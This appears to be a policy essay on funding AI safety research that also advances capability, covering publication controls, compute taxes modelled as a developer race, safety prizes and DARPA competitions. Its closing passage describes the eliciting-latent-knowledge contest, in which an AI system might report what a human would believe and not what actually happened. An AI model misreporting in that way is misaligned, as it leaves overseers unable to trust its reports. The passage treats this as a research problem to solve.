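American policy has long discouraged restrictions on publishing unclassified research. In the early 1980s officials worried that the Soviet Union was learning too much from American universities. A panel of the National Academies concluded in 1982 that openness was worth more than secrecy for most university research, apart from a small grey area. In 1985 President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which is still the basis of federal policy. Under the directive, federally funded "fundamental research", roughly the basic and applied work that scientists ordinarily publish, should stay unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control, the funding agency should classify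 the research, and should decide whether to do so before it awards the grant. The directive allows other restrictions only where a statute provides for them.

This approach has considerable advantages. Researchers know before they start whether they will be able to publish, and an official who dislikes a paper can't suppress it with a phone call. Classification also comes with security clearances and established procedures, which the officials handling the bird flu papers lacked. The 2012 biology policy complied with the directive by making redaction voluntary.

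The two permitted choices, open publication and classification, are both poor for entangled AI research. Publication gives the data-saving method to everyone, and classification keeps the uncertainty training from nearly all the academics and companies that could use it. Redaction and vetted sharing are attempts to work in the grey area between them, which the 1982 panel thought was small.

A charity or a foreign government can attach any publication condition to a grant, since NSDD-189 binds only US agencies, but American universities might refuse it. Many have rules against letting sponsors veto publication, and a university that accepts such a veto can lose the exemption from export controls that fundamental research enjoys. It might then need a licence before a foreign student could work on a controlled technology, which is a serious problem in a field with as many foreign students as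 AI. Defence contractors face stricter terms and generally need approval to release even unclassified results, unless the Pentagon has designated the project as fundamental research.

### The cost of wartime secrecy

The best evidence on how secrecy affects later research comes from the Second World War. From July 1940 the US patent office could order applicants to keep their inventions secret. Anyone who disobeyed would lose the patent rights, and a year later Congress added a fine of up to $10,000 and up to two years in prison. The patent office issued about 11,200 of these orders, covering roughly one application in 25, on subjects from radar to synthetic rubber. In November 1945 it cancelled nearly all of them at once.

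Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used that mass cancellation as a natural experiment. Officials had chosen the more important inventions for secrecy, so simply comparing secret and open patents would mislead. But secrecy might have lasted five years for an invention from 1940 and only a few months for one from 1945. Gross therefore compared secret patents with open ones of the same technical class and filing year, and measured how the citation gap changed over the war. Among firms without government research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940. By another estimate, they received about 1.65 times as many citations.

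The damage to follow-on work faded. Longer secrecy reduced citations from inventions three or four years later, but had little effect on citations from inventions after that. Gross describes this as a lost generation of inventions rather than permanent forgetting. The effect on firms lasted longer. Those with a high share of secret patents were more likely to stop patenting in the affected technologies, and the difference was still visible in the late 1950s. The difference came mainly from small firms and firms without a government contract.

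Secrecy also appears to have worked. Gross traced 1,143 technical terms that first appeared in the titles of wartime patents, and found that terms from secret patents did not become markedly more common in books until 1945, when the secrecy orders ended.

The government's own research contractors could ask permission to disclose secret inventions to trusted suppliers, and Gross found no detectable loss of citations to their patents. This is the most encouraging result for a funder considering vetted sharing. Citations may not have fallen because limited sharing kept the follow-on research going. But the contractors also had a guaranteed customer, so it is hard to know how much the sharing helped.

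### Cheaper mice

Even a modest obstacle to access can narrow research. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) studied mice genetically engineered with methods patented by the chemical company DuPont. Academics needed costly licences and had to report to DuPont every year. In 1998 and 1999, NIH negotiated agreements that reduced this to a one-page form and a small fee for two kinds of mouse, Cre-lox and Onco. Access to the more common "knock-out" mice did not change, so they could serve as a comparison.

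*Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (American Economic Association, 2016) reports on a study that linked 2,171 mouse strains to the papers that first described them and tracked those papers' citations. Most of the new citations to mice that had become cheaper came from researchers who hadn't cited them before, often at new institutions, and the topics became more varied. The change didn't seem to discourage scientists from creating more such mice.

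The papers about these mice were public all along, so this is evidence about friction rather than secrecy. A vetting process also creates friction. Established labs would fill in the forms, but a philosopher or statistician with an unusual idea about AI honesty might not bother, which would be a loss for a young field that benefits from outsiders.

If a funder's purpose is to slow capability research, fewer follow-on inventions are partly a success. The funder most needs to know how many safety improvements it loses for each capability improvement it prevents. Neither study provides that figure, because a count of patents or citations doesn't separate safety improvements from capability improvements.

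### What AI funders and labs do now

The Alignment Project is one of the largest funds for independent research on AI alignment. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) leads it, and the other backers include the Canadian government's AI institute, several charities, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects.

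The Alignment Project's terms encourage researchers to share their results. Assessors consider how applicants plan to do this, according to UK AISI's *How to apply*. The project accepts papers and code as finished work, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). Researchers own any intellectual property, but they give the project a free worldwide licence that it can pass on to others. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* asks for progress reports and a final report, but does not mention any review of papers before publication. Other members of the coalition can set their own terms.

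UK AISI is more cautious about its own work than about the research it funds, and acknowledges that it cannot publish the full scope of its methods because they are sensitive. It could extend some of that caution to its grants fairly easily by requiring review before publication. Government-funded projects use a standard, non-negotiable agreement, so a review clause would apply to every new recipient. Outside defence contracts, though, few AI funders seem to impose one.

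Companies already review their researchers' papers for their own reasons. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (*Financial Times*, April 2025) reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules, imposing a six-month embargo on certain papers and requiring several approvals before publication. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

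An embargo of this kind probably slows the spread of capability findings to competitors. But Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that, according to the researchers, the company also held back work showing weaknesses in its own models and in OpenAI's. Outsiders need such findings to judge whether a model is safe. A public funder wouldn't have the same commercial motive, but it would have to prevent its reviewers from using a rule about dangerous capabilities to suppress embarrassing results.

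### Would reviewers hold back the right things?

Reviewers would have to judge how far a finding advances safety and how far it advances capability, which tax inspectors cannot do. Reviewers would have better evidence, because they would see the finding and its test results, while an inspector sees only a budget line and a project title. But the team will usually have tested its method on a small model, so reviewers would have to guess what a developer with thousands of times more computing power could do with it.

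They would also tend to withhold too much. If they release a paper and someone misuses it, they are easy to blame, but nobody hears about a safety improvement that never happened because they withheld a paper. The wartime patent office had this problem. It could impose secrecy on one agency's recommendation but could lift it only if all four reviewing agencies agreed, and an official at the time admitted to a natural tendency to "play it safe". Of 4,837 secrecy orders in the records of the main wartime research agency, Gross found only 311 marked as cancelled. When Congress made the system permanent in 1951, it gave applicants a right of appeal and limited each order to a year unless an agency renewed it. An AI funder should adopt both the right of appeal and the time limit.

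Keeping a safety method secret can also defeat its purpose, because a method protects people only from the models that use it. If five companies run dangerous systems and only four have access to the uncertainty training, the public is still exposed to the fifth company's system. In some theoretical work on competing developers, full sharing slows the race between them.

If only safety grants carry the condition, a young researcher who needs publications can avoid it by moving to capability research, where companies also pay better. The small firms Gross studied reacted similarly to secrecy, leaving the technologies in which it was common. A funder could reduce the incentive to leave by promising to decide on publication within, say, 30 days and by paying for another year's work when it withholds a paper. It could also limit the condition to new training methods and exempt tests of existing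 models.

### The case for publishing more

Some proposals would instead increase publication. The proposed American tax credit would require it, and Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want the leading companies to tell the public much more about how AI progress happens. Most of that knowledge now stays inside the companies, which makes it harder for governments and outside scientists to prepare for AI systems that automate AI research. They point out that openness used to be normal. In 2020 OpenAI published details of GPT-3's design, training and data, and in 2022 Google published detailed results on how a model's abilities grow with its size, data and computing power.

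They think the security risk is manageable because most or all of the leading American and Chinese companies probably know the general science already. Publishing it would inform the public without changing who is ahead. They would still keep this publication voluntary and reserve legal duties for matters such as risk management and safety incidents. They also accept that companies may need to keep some breakthroughs private, particularly those that foreign developers lack.

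The case for putting conditions on publication, like the case for publication review, depends on whether the people one worries about already know the finding. A reviewer who asked only whether a paper improves capability would hold back a great deal of harmless common knowledge. It is better to ask what the paper would add to what the leading labs know, but an academic reviewer often can't answer that because the labs have stopped publishing. If companies were more open, it would be easier to review grant-funded papers sensibly.

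### The limits of a grant agreement

Grant conditions mostly do not reach the companies that build the most capable models, because those companies pay for their own research. OpenAI gave the Alignment Project $7.5 million while arguing that frontier labs are uniquely placed to do the alignment research that needs their models and large amounts of computing power. If so, the findings with the largest capability externalities will often come from projects that no outside funder can review. A funder also cannot stop a company from independently making the same discovery as a grantee, or from hiring the researcher who made it.

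The American biology policy uses federal funding to influence privately funded research too. An institution that takes any federal money for life sciences must have a system for finding its privately funded dangerous research and must report that research every year. The United States Government can only encourage institutions without federal money to follow the same procedures, and it notes that stopping all such research would take legislation. The policy also leaves most purely computational work outside its ban, including software that designs new organisms. For frontier AI research, the equivalent of that legislation might have to be an international agreement, and MIRI's *Our Work* lists a June 2026 report on how countries could verify restrictions on AI research under such an agreement.

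A review clause can do some good when researchers at a university or small non-profit find something that the big developers don't already know. The funder could then publish the safety tests, share the training recipe with a few groups that would use it well, and revisit the decision after a year. This might happen only a few times in a portfolio of 60 projects. The clause would add little burden if reviewers cleared the other papers quickly, but a lot if they treated every paper as potentially dangerous.

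## Taxes on computing power

A tax on compute would reach the large developers that grant conditions miss, because they all need chips, data centres and electricity. A government could tax chips when a company buys them, electricity when a data centre uses it, or the calculations themselves, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). None of these taxes would require officials to decide what the research was for.

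### The case for taxing an input

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms and trained models, which are easy to copy and hard to control. Chips are physical objects, and a large training run often needs thousands of them in a data centre that draws a lot of power. A few companies dominate the key steps in making chips. Regulators can also measure and check computing power.

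Taxes also have a practical advantage, which Faivre and Cen (2026) point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*: governments already know how to assess, collect and audit them. The US Congress can also pass a tax bill by simple majority through budget reconciliation, while other AI laws often need enough votes to overcome a filibuster. Faivre and Cen think a tax should fall early in the supply chain when the harm is hard to reverse and comes from making a product rather than using it. This favours taxing compute over taxing customers if the main fear is what a frontier model could do once it exists.

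Unlike a flat subsidy, a compute tax can also change how projects rank by profit. In the earlier example, extra pretraining earned a developer $6 million and a detector for unfamiliar inputs lost $6 million. Suppose the pretraining needs $5 million of compute and the detector needs $500,000. A tax of more than 120 per cent would make the pretraining unprofitable, but it would also add at least $600,000 to the loss on the detector. The tax can discourage the project that mainly adds capability, but someone would still have to fund the detector.

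All this assumes that AI becomes safer when developers use less compute. That isn't obvious, because they use compute for safety research as well.

### A race between two developers

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, built a model to find out when a higher compute price makes AI safer. In its simplest form, two developers race to build a new AI system. Each buys compute and divides it between performance and safety, with these results:

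p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

X_p and X_s are the amounts of compute that a developer spends on performance and safety. Performance, p, is how capable its system becomes. Safety, s, is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster, so s = 9 means a 90 per cent chance of avoiding one. B and A measure how productively the developer turns compute into performance and safety. The exponents β and α measure how fast each grows as the developer adds compute. If α is 0.5, for example, a developer has to quadruple its safety compute to double its safety.

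The remaining symbol, θ, describes how performance affects safety. A more capable system is harder to make safe when θ is positive and easier when θ is negative. At θ = 1, doubling performance halves safety unless the developer spends more on safety. Jensen and colleagues suggest that θ might be low or negative for products such as self-driving cars, which are unlikely to sell unless they are both capable and safe.

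The developers compete for a prize worth 1. Each one's chance of winning, q, is its share of their combined performance. If a disaster happens, nobody gets the prize and each developer bears a cost d. A developer therefore tries to maximise:

σ × q − (1 − σ) × d − r × (X_s + X_p)

Here σ is the chance that no disaster happens, and r is the price of a unit of compute. In the main version, either developer can cause a disaster, so σ is the product of their separate chances of avoiding one. In another version, only the winner can cause a disaster.

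Much of the two developers' spending on performance is wasteful for them jointly, because if both double their performance, each still has the same chance of winning. A tax that makes both cut back equally would also leave those chances unchanged, which is the main reason to hope that it would improve safety.

### When a higher price makes AI safer

Substituting the first equation into the second gives:

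s = (A ÷ B^θ) × X_s^α × X_p^(−θβ)

If a developer multiplies both kinds of compute by c, its safety changes by a factor of c^(α − θβ). More compute therefore reduces safety when θ > α/β. A higher price makes developers buy less compute, so it increases safety when θ is above this threshold and reduces safety when θ is below it.

A higher price might also change how developers divide their compute. To account for this, Jensen and colleagues solved for the Nash equilibrium, in which neither developer can do better by changing only its own choices. For identical developers, the threshold was still α/β, whether both could cause a disaster or only the winner could.

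If α and β are both 0.5, the threshold is 1. The table shows what happens to safety when both developers double or halve all their compute. The last column assumes that each developer began with a 90 per cent chance of avoiding disaster, so the chance that both would avoid it began at 81 per cent.

| θ | Effect of capability on safety | Safety after doubling compute | Safety after halving compute | Chance of no disaster after halving |
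|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Makes it much harder | × 0.84 | × 1.19 | 84% |
| 0.5 | Makes it somewhat harder | × 1.19 | × 0.84 | 78% |
| −0.5 | Makes it easier | × 1.68 | × 0.59 | 71% |

A compute tax does harm in the bottom row, where capability helps safety and developers lose some of both. It also raises the risk in the middle row, even though capability makes AI more dangerous there, because developers cut their safety compute too and that effect is larger. So even if more capable AI is riskier, other things equal, it does not follow that a compute tax would reduce the risk.

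There seems to be no good estimate of θ for frontier AI, and the evidence on its sign is mixed. Scores on many safety benchmarks improve as models become more capable, which suggests that θ is negative for whatever those benchmarks measure. But Moonshot's model became much better at hacking as its training expanded, which suggests that θ is positive for cyberattacks. If the sign of θ differs between risks, the same tax could make false medical advice more common and dangerous cyberattacks rarer.

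### Cheaper compute for a trusted developer

A government could instead charge developers different prices, for example by subsidising compute for the one it trusts most. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy to a single developer makes disaster very unlikely. Its rival becomes practically unable to compete, so the subsidised developer can stop worrying about the race and spend its cheap compute on safety. This result depends on the prize having a fixed value. If the developer also wants a more capable system for its own sake, it may keep spending on performance after its rival falls behind. The policy would also leave only one company at the frontier, which many people would consider a danger in itself.

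Unless θ is fairly low, a small compute subsidy for one developer reduces safety, for much the same reason that cheap compute for everyone reduces it when θ is high. The government's reason for trusting that developer also matters.

Suppose one developer correctly believes safety is hard to achieve and the other underestimates the difficulty. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising the first developer is better when the second is sufficiently overconfident, but subsidising the second may be safer when their beliefs are closer. If either developer can cause a disaster, subsidising the first is not always better, even when their beliefs differ greatly.

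Suppose instead that the two developers agree about the difficulty, but one has more to lose from a disaster. In many of the cases Jensen and colleagues tried, it was safer to subsidise the developer with less to lose. A subsidy to the careful developer puts its rival behind, and the rival cuts corners to catch up. The careful developer may not be able to add enough safety to compensate. If the reckless developer gets the subsidy, it has less need to cut corners, and the careful one won't sacrifice much safety to keep up.

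Jensen, writing as quevivasbien, asked the same question about taxes in *Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors*. With α, β and θ all at 0.5, raising the price for either developer reduced safety, but raising it for the careful developer reduced safety less. With θ at 1.5, raising the price for either developer increased safety, and raising it for the careful one increased safety more. Jensen wasn't certain why, but suspected that a careful developer would protect its safety spending when its costs rose and a reckless one would not.

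Governments are unlikely to tax companies for being careful, and doing so would be a bad idea because every company would then have a reason to look reckless. The model omits this effect by treating each developer's fear of disaster as fixed. Its result is more useful as a warning against giving modest favours to a developer that is only somewhat safer than its rivals.

One developer, the leader, may also be better at building capable systems. When either developer can cause a disaster and θ is low, subsidising the leader is worse than subsidising the laggard, because a wider gap pushes the laggard to cut corners. When θ is high enough, subsidising the leader is better, because a bigger lead reduces the pressure on it to cut corners. In an example where the leader is twice as productive and the subsidy halves the price of compute, the safest policy at very high θ is to subsidise neither developer.

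### What the model leaves out

Jensen and colleagues checked these results numerically instead of proving them. They chose many combinations of values for the symbols, had a computer find the equilibrium for each one, and accepted a claim if it held every time. They call the claims "robust observations about the model's behavior", but a claim could still fail for a combination they did not test.

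The model also assumes a fixed set of developers, so it leaves out what could be one of the tax's main effects: driving a developer out of the race or discouraging a new one from joining. If three developers each have a 90 per cent chance of avoiding disaster, the chance that all three avoid it is about 73 per cent. With two developers it is 81 per cent, so a tax that made the third give up could improve safety even if the other two became slightly less careful.

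More importantly for entangled research, the model lets capability affect safety, but safety compute adds nothing to performance. In practice, training on human feedback improves both. One way to include this is to multiply performance by X_s^0.25, which gives safety compute a modest capability externality. With α and β still at 0.5, the threshold from the scaling calculation falls from 1 to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.25), or about 0.67. This entanglement strengthens the case for a uniform tax, because safety compute then also contributes to the race.

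### An exemption for safety compute

Charging only for performance compute would improve the tax. If developers halve X_p and leave X_s unchanged, safety in the original model rises by a factor of 1.68 when θ is 1.5 and 1.19 when θ is 0.5. The exemption turns the loss at θ = 0.5, the middle row of the table, into a gain. When θ is −0.5, safety still falls, but by 16 per cent instead of 41 per cent.

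However, the exemption requires the government to decide which compute is for safety. As with a tax credit, developers would have an incentive to relabel ordinary work as safety work. At a tax rate of 50 per cent, a developer with a compute bill of $1 billion would save $50 million by relabelling $100 million of ordinary work.

Records from data centres would help only a little. Cloud companies already collect information on whether their customers are training models or running finished ones. But chips do much the same arithmetic whether a developer is training a model to be honest or to please customers. To tell the two apart, an auditor would have to read the training data and understand the purpose of the project, which is work that a compute tax was supposed to avoid.

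A government could give every developer the same tax-free allowance, regardless of how the developer used its computing power. This would spare academics and small safety groups most of the tax, and nobody would have to argue about whether a project counted as safety research. It would do little for the safety teams at the largest developers, whose compute bills would far exceed any sensible allowance.

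### Better algorithms and foreign data centres

Compute is only one ingredient of capability, and developers keep finding ways to need less of it. If a new training method needs 20 per cent less compute, a model taxed at 25 per cent costs no more to train than it did before the tax. If the method halves the compute required, the government has to raise the tax to 150 per cent to keep the model as expensive as it was under the original tax. Better chips cause a similar problem for a tax on each FLOP, because they lower the untaxed price of a calculation.

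The tax would also reward developers for finding ways to use less compute, much as higher fuel prices encouraged more efficient combustion engines. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), which includes a charge per FLOP among its policy options, treats this incentive as an advantage because more efficient AI would be cheaper to use and waste less energy. It is a serious drawback for a government worried about dangerous capabilities, since getting more out of each chip is capability research. A developer can use the compute it saves to train a larger model, and once it publishes the method, developers who pay no tax can use it too.

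Some dangerous systems need little compute. Sastry and colleagues mention specialised military AI as an example that compute controls would probably miss. They also recommend exempting small-scale computing, to protect privacy and avoid burdening ordinary users. A tax with this exemption would be easier to run, but it would not cover small dangerous models.

Developers could also move their compute abroad. Ostertag (2026) argues in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* that a tax would drive investment out of the United States and slow productivity growth. Even if nobody moved, a national tax would raise the price of compute for domestic developers but not for their foreign rivals. The threshold of α/β applies only when everyone faces the same price, so a government would have to consider how untaxed rivals would respond.

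Taxing chips at or near the factory could reach developers in many countries, because so few companies make the best chips. The countries that host those companies would have to cooperate, and buyers would have a stronger reason to smuggle chips or develop their own. Electricity is easy to meter, but Faivre and Cen note that AI is hard to separate from other computing. A search engine, for instance, uses electricity to answer queries and also produces data that developers use to train models.

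### The taxes that politicians proposed in 2026

Most of the AI taxes that American politicians proposed in 2026 aim to raise revenue, protect jobs or address local costs. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) catalogues taxes on data centres, chips, tokens and other targets. The aims it lists include making companies pay their fair share, protecting communities from the costs of data centres, discouraging layoffs and checking concentrated power. Reducing the danger of AI systems is not one of the main aims.

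The bills and plans in Washington have similar purposes:

- **Tokens:** Representative Greg Casar's bill in the U.S. Congress, the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), would tax the use of tokens and create Work Protection Administration. Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* quotes a co-sponsor, Representative Sara Jacobs, who says it would help create jobs for workers whom AI leaves behind.
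- **Data centres:** Senator Ron Wyden proposed an excise tax on data centres and the loss of some existing tax breaks, according to Becker (2026), in *Wyden proposes new taxes on data centers*. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) presents his later plans as a matter of wages and "fair contributions".
- **Electricity:** Virginia's lawmakers approved what Faivre and Cen describe as apparently the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) reports that an energy tax is also among the plans that progressives in Washington have floated to spread the wealth of the AI boom.
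- **Company shares:** Senator Bernie Sanders's sovereign wealth fund bill would impose a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in stock. It would leave the price of compute unchanged.

Some supporters of a compute tax do want to slow AI down, as Ostertag acknowledges while arguing against them. But that goal conflicts with raising revenue. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* points out that a tax high enough to reduce AI use sharply would shrink its own base, while one that raised a lot would probably do little to slow AI.

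The token tax shows how a tax's aim shapes its design. In *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) argue for a token tax to protect public finances and living standards if AI replaces workers. They prefer taxing tokens to taxing FLOPs because a company that halved the calculations behind the same 1,000 tokens would also halve its FLOP tax, even though those tokens would replace as much human work as before. Charging the tax where the customer is would also stop developers from escaping it by moving their data centres.

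Some proposals would tax only final consumers of AI services and exempt sales between businesses. Korinek and Lockwood, in *Future tax policy*, also propose distinguishing final AI services from productive investment. This is a sensible way to raise revenue without discouraging investment, but it is nearly the opposite of what a safety tax should do. A student using a chatbot would pay the tax, while a developer training a more dangerous model, or using AI agents to design one, would pay nothing on that work.

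Token taxes are also hard to audit. Different models can split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, and some produce hidden reasoning that the customer never sees. Irwin and colleagues propose having cloud companies check the counts and charging a standard rate when the checks fail, but they say the methods for this need more research. A company that runs an open model on its own chips would be even harder to tax.

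A tax meant only to raise revenue could still help if the government spent the money on safety. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that works on AI testing, at least $84 million a year. A tax of 0.1 per cent on $100 billion of chip purchases would raise $100 million. A rate that low would hardly affect how much compute developers bought, so the government could collect it without knowing θ.

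### A risk tax and a paced frontier

In *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"*, Sebastian Mallaby describes American policymakers as trying to stay ahead of China, calm an anxious public and keep innovation alive, although these goals partly conflict. His *Foreign Affairs* essay "The AI Trilemma" argues for a "risk tax", which of the tax proposals here most clearly aims at safety. A tax suits the trilemma fairly well, because companies can keep innovating where they think the benefits justify the charge.

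The tax rate is hard to set. Faivre and Cen include catastrophic risk among the costs that AI developers impose on other people, but they consider its probability and expected harm too speculative to measure accurately in advance. A government could use compute as a proxy for risk, but it would again have to guess θ. It could also vary the rate with the danger of each model, but it would then need safety tests that could withstand a challenge from a company with billions of dollars at stake.

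The think tank IFP has a more targeted proposal. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to "pace" automated AI development. IFP shares some of their worry about AI systems that do most of the research on their successors, but finds "pace" vague. It proposes that experts first specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company crosses a threshold, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff to other work, such as running existing models for customers, developing new applications, or doing research that makes AI safer or society more resilient.

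This would avoid slowing AI before the danger appears. IFP also wants any policy to interfere as little as possible with the spread of existing AI and to avoid putting cautious developers at a disadvantage. A flat compute tax would hinder that spread, because it taxes a hospital's use of a model at the same rate as an automated attempt to build a better one. A tax on automated research would fit IFP's aims better if it took effect only at the threshold. IFP does not commit to a tax and leaves open how far the government should influence where compute goes.

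Such a tax would still have to distinguish between uses of compute. Separating training from running models would not work, because developers also do research by running finished models as AI agents that write code and plan experiments. An exemption for safety research would also bring back the labelling problem. IFP recommends work on technology for verifying how developers use their chips, including a fully verifiable data centre, but a system that could confirm that agents were running experiments might still not show what the results could be used for.

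An easier option would be to tax the compute a developer keeps for itself and exempt what it sells to outside customers. The developer would then have a reason to move chips from internal research to customers, as IFP wants, without anyone having to define safety. One drawback is that its safety team would pay the tax too. A developer might also set up a friendly company to buy the compute and do its research, but an auditor could check who owned that company and where the results went.

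## Prizes and payments for demonstrated safety

A compute tax can discourage projects but not fund them. A funder that wants a particular safety result can promise money to whoever achieves it and pay nothing until someone does. Economists call this pull funding, as opposed to push funding, such as grants, which pays for research in advance.

With pull funding, the funder doesn't need to know which research will lead to the result, or what else that research will yield. A lab gains nothing by renaming its reliability project as safety research, because the new name doesn't help it pass the test. *Safe AI Made in the EU* (Rehse, Valet and Walter, 2024), a proposal from the German economic institute ZEW, adds that governments know they need safer AI but not who is best placed to develop it, or how. Pull funding leaves that choice, and the risk of failure, with the developers.

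### A prize for a stated target

Rehse and colleagues want the EU to announce a series of safety milestones for generative AI, each with a fixed reward for the first developer whose model reaches it. The others could then compete for the next one. A milestone might concern how often a model states falsehoods when the user has explicitly asked for facts. Developers could use any method, and Rehse and colleagues hope they would find something for safety like the scaling laws for capability, the regular patterns by which models improve as developers add data and parameters. Those patterns helped labs raise billions of dollars because investors could see roughly what more spending would buy.

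A model that refused to answer anything would never state a falsehood, so the milestones also need a standard for usefulness. If officials kept that standard at the level of existing models, it would only keep useless models from winning, but if they raised it with every milestone, the EU would also be paying for capability.

The reward has to be large enough to attract serious competitors, and only the developers know how large that is. Rehse and colleagues suggest a way to find out. A random sample of registered developers would state the smallest reward that would make them compete and the most they would pay for an advanced AI chip. Each would then get the chance, or ideally the obligation, to buy chips at the price offered by a developer that had asked for a similar reward. For example, a developer might need €10 million and value a chip at €20,000. If it asked for €50 million, it would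 be matched with developers with bigger plans, who might value a chip at €30,000, and it would overpay by €10,000 per chip.

This could work with many respondents, because no single answer would change the reward much. But with three or four serious contenders, one exaggerated answer might raise the reward by millions, which would easily cover the loss on a few chips. Rehse and colleagues acknowledge that developers might also collude, but they would still rather set the rewards too high than too low.

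### A promise to buy

An advance market commitment is a binding promise to buy a product that does not yet exist, at a set price, if it meets stated criteria. Unlike a prize, which can reward a single prototype, the commitment pays for each unit, so the developer must also manufacture and deliver the product.

In the best-known example, five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion in 2009 to buying vaccines for poor countries against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Manufacturers would receive $7 a dose for roughly the first fifth of their supply and at most $3.50 for the rest. In a 2020 review cited by Rehse and colleagues, the economists Kremer, Levin and Snyder counted three vaccines and more than 150 million immunised children, and estimated that about 700,000 lives had been saved.

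The first two vaccines, from Pfizer and GSK, were already close to market when the scheme began. The money mostly bought factory capacity and lower prices, so the scheme's success is weaker evidence that a promise to buy can lead to an invention. Few AI safety products are as close to completion as those vaccines were.

### A subsidy for certified safety

A government could also pay a developer for making its whole operation safe. In the race model behind the analysis of compute taxes, Jensen and colleagues changed only the price of compute. Jensen, writing as quevivasbien in *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, summarises later work with the same co-authors, Robert Trager and Nicholas Emery-Xu, on three other policies:

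- A third party subsidises safety research only.
- An auditor checks whether a developer's spending plans would achieve a threshold level of safety. If they would, the developer gets a subsidy on all its spending.
- The auditor makes the same check, but there is no subsidy, and a developer that fails pays a penalty.

Subsidies for safety research, certified subsidies and penalties all generally promote safety better than a compute subsidy that developers can use as they like. Certified subsidies and penalties can be much more effective than subsidies for safety research, both in the safety they produce and in what they cost.

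Suppose, for example, that a developer spends $40 million on safety and would need to spend $60 million to reach the threshold. It values the additional safety at $12 million, so it doesn't spend the other $20 million. A 40 per cent subsidy on safety research would cut the developer's share of that $20 million to $12 million, just enough to persuade it to spend the money. But the government would pay 40 per cent of the whole $60 million, or $24 million. A payment of $8 million on certification would have the same effect. An $8 million penalty for missing the threshold would also work, and would cost the government nothing if the developer complied.

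As the earlier model showed, favouring an already careful developer can backfire if that developer becomes less safe or its rivals take more risks to keep up. Jensen argues that certification avoids both problems, because a developer qualifies only if it will meet the target after receiving the subsidy. This seems right for the favoured developer, but it is less clear for a rival with no realistic chance of qualifying, which still falls behind and still has a reason to take more risks.

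Developers might even welcome a penalty, because each may prefer to be careful as long as the others are too, and a penalty makes each more confident that the others will be. Using a different model, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) find in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that a well-placed safety standard can benefit every company subject to it for a similar reason. They also find that a weak standard can reduce safety, so a threshold that is easy to reach could be worse than no threshold.

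Jensen's auditor examines plans, so the government pays for a prediction of safety. It could withhold part of the subsidy until tests on the finished system confirmed the prediction. Who chooses the auditor also matters. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticises American proposals under which developers would typically select and pay the private organisations that certify them. Connecticut has enacted a pilot with up to five such organisations. Their certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it. If a certificate also brought a subsidy, developers would have even more reason to look for a lenient certifier.

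### Two DARPA competitions

In 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could cross about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert. No vehicle got further than eight miles, so DARPA did not award the prize. It offered $2 million the next year, and five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. In 2007 six vehicles completed a course with traffic on a disused air base. Google later hired several of the leading engineers for the project that became Waymo.

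No vehicle finished DARPA's 2004 Grand Challenge, which is a good argument for paying by results, because a grant would have cost the same however far the vehicles went. The prizes cost DARPA little partly because universities and sponsors paid for most of the engineering.

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, was closer to AI safety. Teams built systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. DARPA awarded $29.5 million in total. Seven small companies received $1 million each to help them take part, seven semi-finalists received $2 million each, and the top three finalists shared $8.5 million. In the final, the systems found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

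The security company Trail of Bits (2025), which came second and won $3 million, describes its system, Buttercup, as ready for production use. Buttercup made more than 100,000 requests to language models and wrote the largest repair in the competition, at over 300 lines. It is useful to defenders, but finding a flaw and writing an input to trigger it is also much of what an attacker must do. DARPA required the finalists to release their systems as open source, which made the systems available to small organisations and to criminals.

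Delaney writes in *AI safety prizes* (2026) that a prize suits a problem when nobody can predict who will solve it, judges can easily verify a solution, and publicity would help. Both competitions met these conditions. Verification was easy because anyone can see whether a car has crossed a desert, and DARPA knew where it had planted the flaws.

### Prizes in AI safety so far

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit in California, held a contest on "eliciting latent knowledge". For example, an AI system might guard a diamond and predict what a security camera will show. If a thief puts a screen in front of the camera, the system might contain the information that the diamond is gone while a person watching the video sees nothing wrong. The centre wanted a training method that would make such a system report what had happened rather than what the person would believe.

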